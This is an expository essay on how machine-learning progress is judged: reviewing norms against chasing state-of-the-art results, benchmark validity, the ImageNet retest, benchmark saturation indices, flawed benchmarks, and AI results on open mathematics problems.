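The written rules already reflect many of the critics' points. ACL Rolling Review tells its reviewers that "SOTA results are neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution", and that falling short of a record is a problem only if the authors claim one. It also defends negative results and simple methods, and discourages demands for comparison with closed commercial models, which may have seen the test data and about which outsiders know too little. It asks reviewers to look out for poorly tuned baselines, the best result from an unknown number of trials, and missing information about statistical significance. A reviewer who followed these guidelines would catch much of what Lipton and Steinhardt complained about.

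ICLR's reviewer guide says that the lack of a record score is not by itself grounds for rejection. NeurIPS has focused on reporting, and has authors state on a checklist, for example, whether they give error bars. Oh argues that the field's existing checklists mainly help others repeat an experiment and do less to show whether one model is better than another.

There is much less evidence that reviewers follow such rules. Rogers and Augenstein describe how AAAI tried in 2013 to favour exciting but imperfect papers by telling reviewers how to turn their separate ratings into an overall recommendation. The reviewers often ignored these instructions. ARR has warned against the SOTA shortcut since 2021, yet Purkayastha and colleagues found it in reviews from 2022. They also cite a report on the 2023 ACL conference in which shortcuts of all kinds made up 24.3% of the problems authors reported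 with their reviews. Without comparable figures from before the warnings, nobody can tell whether this is an improvement.

The share of ACL abstracts with SOTA language fell from 33% to 20%. The rules may have caused the fall, but so may a change in what researchers study. Many language researchers now study the behaviour of large commercial models that they could not hope to outperform, so they have less reason to announce a record.

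Specific feedback may work better than general rules. In an experiment by Purkayastha and colleagues, two pairs of doctoral students rewrote the same 50 reviews. Both pairs had ARR's guidelines, but only one was also told which passages contained shortcuts. Judges preferred that pair's versions to the originals in 85% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, and to the other pair's versions in 70% to 75%. However, the students were rewriting other people's reviews, in which the shortcuts had already been labelled, and the judges assessed the text of the reviews rather than decisions to accept papers.

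ACL Rolling Review (ARR) is now trying something similar on a larger scale. REVAS, an optional tool, checks a reviewer's draft list of weaknesses and flags comments that need work. In March 2026 it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and the reviewers' edits raised the quality scores, but REVAS itself produced those scores. It also checked only general qualities then, such as whether a comment was specific. ARR added the check for "not SOTA" in the May round, which it planned to judge partly by whether authors complained less about their reviews. Author complaints would be better evidence than the tool's own scores, though the extra load on reviewers in the same round will make the comparison difficult.

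Other reformers would rather reward people who find the errors that reviewers miss. Lipton and Steinhardt wanted conferences to make room for critical papers, which may question a problem or a method of inquiry without offering a new algorithm. In a position paper, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed that machine learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could publish peer-reviewed corrections of earlier work. The track would suit a study like that of Melis and colleagues, and it would give researchers a career reason to re-tune old baselines, which reviewers cannot do in the few unpaid hours they have for each paper.

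## What high scores and saturated benchmarks say about progress

Even a well-tuned and honestly reported record is only a score on one test. Whether it is also evidence of a broader ability depends on the test's construct validity, meaning how well the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Raji and colleagues think two of the field's most celebrated benchmarks lack construct validity.

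### Tests built from what was at hand

Raji and colleagues compare ImageNet and GLUE to the museum in the Sesame Street book that gave their paper its title. The museum, which Grover visits, claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots) and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

One of ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Its categories, which range from single dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", came from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose. The objects tend to be in the middle of the picture. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

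GLUE's makers began with some 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped tasks with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. In the remaining tasks, a model classifies an English sentence or a pair of sentences. These tasks do not cover pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on the situation, or properly test negation.

A test of general ability would need to sample that ability systematically, based on a theory of its parts. Adding tasks to a collection assembled for convenience would not help, because someone still has to choose them. People still treat high scores as evidence of general ability. In January 2021, Microsoft described its model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, as a milestone toward general AI.

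Protein structure prediction is a good example of the narrow, practical kind of test that Raji and colleagues would keep. The researchers who won a Nobel Prize for it in 2024 had competed to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, so they were tested on the task itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls this the first Nobel Prize for benchmark-driven research.

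For broader questions, Raji and colleagues recommend other methods. Test suites check a skill item by item, adversarial tests use inputs designed to make the model fail, and audits compare its errors across groups of people. They also recommend ablation studies and measurements of energy use, memory and sensitivity to changes in the training data. These methods show where a model is weak instead of ranking it, which is more useful to an engineer but doesn't produce a record to announce.

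The argument shows that scores on a convenient collection of tasks need not carry over to anything else. It takes experiments to find out whether they do, and in computer vision they carried over better than the critics had reason to expect.

### The retest of ImageNet

Researchers had tuned their models against the same public ImageNet images for almost a decade. Statisticians would expect this to spoil the test, because models come to fit the particular images in it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a second test set of 10,000 new images. They took photographs from the same website and period as the originals, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories.

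Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%. On the more lenient top-five measure, its accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point.

Either the models had overfitted to the old images or the new ones were slightly harder. Later models lost the least accuracy, whereas overfitting should have made them lose the most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test. Across all the models, the new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. A model with 70% on the old test would get about 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get 68.6%, so a ten-point gain on the old test corresponded to about eleven points on the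 new one. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images.

The ranking hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both tests. At the top, however, the original leader, with 82.9%, fell to third, and the fourth-placed model, with 82.5%, rose to first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images. The retest is therefore good evidence that models improved over years of rising scores, but not that any particular record won by a few tenths of a point reflected a better model.

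It also used photographs of the same kind, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold on very different data. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a test of this. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but making it as different as they could in other ways. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

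Hardt concludes that the real scientific product of benchmarks is the rankings, not the scores. This is the strongest defence of the practice, and Hardt makes it while accepting most of the criticism, including that researchers exploit quirks in the data. It answers Raji and colleagues only in part. A design that does better on ImageNet will probably do better on other collections of labelled images, but an ImageNet score of 83% still doesn't measure how well a machine sees.

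### Whether rankings of language models carry over

Hardt himself doubts that this stability has survived. The ImageNet competitors all trained on the same images, whereas developers of language models train on whatever they can collect from the internet, and outsiders don't know how much of it resembles the test. A worse model may score higher because it trained on more data like the test. Hardt proposes training every model briefly on the same task-specific data before testing it. This makes the comparison fair, but it measures what the models can do after the extra training, and most customers will use them without it.

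Language benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking. When they do this by averaging ranks, adding a new model can reverse the order of two others, even though neither has changed. Suppose Model A beats Model B on three of five tasks, so A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. A weaker Model C then enters, losing to both on A's three good tasks but finishing between them on the other two. A's average rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead.

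Models are becoming too good for people to grade, so researchers use other models as judges. These judges are biased towards their own output. Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, directly compared how benchmarks rank models. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the ability or safety property their makers said they measured. They excluded four saturated benchmarks and four whose results depended too much on answer formatting, leaving 48. If the makers' labels are meaningful, two reasoning tests should rank the models in much the same order, and a reasoning test should agree less with a knowledge test.

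The capability tests met the first condition and failed the second. Rankings from one reasoning test matched those from a knowledge test about as well as those from another reasoning test, and only summarization tests gave distinct rankings. Safety tests often failed the first condition too. Two tests of bias, or two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, could give unrelated or even opposite rankings. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these tests are badly made, since "bias" may cover several different things.

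In a joint analysis, a shared format (multiple choice, for example, or free answers graded by a model) predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark in the announcements of commercial models. In a typical item, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, and model rankings on BBQ-accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests.

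These results give Hardt's defence some support, because a model that does well on one capability test tends to do well on others. They don't show that each test measures the ability it is named for. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability may drive most of the scores and that they did not separate it out. The open models they tested also ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Most tests will rank the largest models above the smallest, so agreement across that range is little evidence about the order of the five best models, which is what a record is about.

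### Measuring how tightly the leaders bunch

Comparing the leading models starts with checking whether a benchmark can still distinguish them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark *saturated* if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the maximum possible. They call it *stagnated* if the top models are indistinguishable but their scores may be far below that maximum.

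Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index compares the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models on a benchmark. A score *s* on *n* items has a standard error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), and the standard error of the gap between the two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. *R* is the gap divided by its standard error, and the index is exp(−*R*²). It equals 1 when the models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 "high" and from 0.9 "very high". Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 reached at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached at least 0.9.

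The result depends heavily on *n*. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items for *n*, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. For example, on a benchmark of 10,000 items, the first model might score 92% and the fifth 90%.

| Value used for *n* | Standard error of the gap | *R* | Index |
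|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the square root) | 4.04 points | 0.49 | 0.78, "high" |
| 10,000 (all items) | 0.40 points | 4.9 | almost 0, "very low" |

If the items are independent, the second row is the standard statistical calculation, and by that calculation a two-point gap is a real difference. Using the square root is a judgment about how to compare benchmarks of very different sizes. When Akhtar and colleagues tested the alternative, the order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less secure than the findings about which benchmarks are more saturated than others.

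The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a high value can mean either saturation or stagnation. If the first and fifth models scored 32% and 30% on the same test, the index would be 0.91. That is higher than it would be for scores of 92% and 90%, because sampling error is larger nearer the middle of the scale. Some of the 29 benchmarks may be hard tests on which every leading model is stuck.

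Akhtar and colleagues also looked for causes. The share of saturated benchmarks was 43% among those less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but the raw trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula includes *n*. Public and private tests had similar levels of saturation, and the researchers advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that hiding the answers doesn't help.

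### Mastery, blunt tests and broken tests

Saturation is good news if the test is valid, the ability is clearly defined and the leading scores are near the true ceiling. The models can then do the task, and researchers should move on. But scores can also bunch together because the test is too small or too easy to show differences that still matter, in which case more or harder questions would separate the models again. The remaining errors may also be mistakes in the test rather than in the models' answers.

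SWE-bench Verified gave models real bug reports from open-source software and ran automated checks on their repairs. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models kept failing had checks that rejected working repairs, and that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the same projects in training. OpenAI retired the benchmark from its own evaluations in 2026. By then a model could score higher because it had memorized more of the projects rather than because it was better at programming, and scores could level off while models were still improving.

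Benchmarks often have faults. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or overlap with training data, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and judged very few of them rigorous. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

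Akhtar and colleagues want larger tests, published margins of error, and rules set in advance for retiring a benchmark. They also suggest updating the questions, for instance with new ones that current models get wrong. But Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports a proof in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that progress on tests updated this way can stall after a few rounds, so the updates may help less than it seems.

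### Evidence from outside the fixed tests

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks and also tests models on tasks from its own office, so it can compare benchmark scores with performance at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) had people grade the office tasks by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but on the office tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task.

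One explanation is that an overall index averages away differences that matter for a particular job. Two earlier models from the same companies were only two points apart on the index, but Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model led in mathematics and Anthropic's in software. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favour easily graded tasks and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on these tests.

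However, the 17 points come from one small employer that graded its own tasks. The October round had only 11 tasks, and the earlier pair of models, which had similar index scores, tied at 65% on them. Similar index scores sometimes go with similar usefulness but don't guarantee it, so a buyer with a particular job in mind would learn more from trying both models on that job.

Mathematics offers a different kind of evidence, because nobody can leak the answer to an unsolved problem. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. An Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models resolved the Riemann hypothesis,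 perhaps the most famous of these problems, on November 20.

This is far better evidence of progress than another point on a crowded leaderboard. It also shows that the leading models' ability to do new mathematics could be growing very fast while their scores on older tests were bunched together, a pattern that is easy to misread as stalled progress.

A count of solved problems doesn't show how often a model fails. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000. About 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, which is roughly 6% of the problems attempted. A list of famous problems solved is also a poor way to compare models, because companies choose which problems to attempt and how much computing to use.

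Twenty-five Fields Medal winners argued in September 2026 that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, their declaration, accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but holds that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. This is the older complaint about SOTA-chasing, and it would stand even if every proof were correct, because a correct proof may leave mathematicians knowing little more than that the statement is true. Some of the proofs did have errors. According to Leech and colleagues, by October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three of its October results, and 14 others had needed repairs.

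The computer scientist Scott Aaronson welcomes the results but shares part of the concern. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value, and he takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central. He allows that people might instead be happy to let AI do the understanding and applying too. The medallists' objection would then lose its practical force, though anyone who values human understanding for its own sake could still hold it. Counting solved problems can't settle that disagreement, because a theorem counts the same whether or not anyone has understood its proof.
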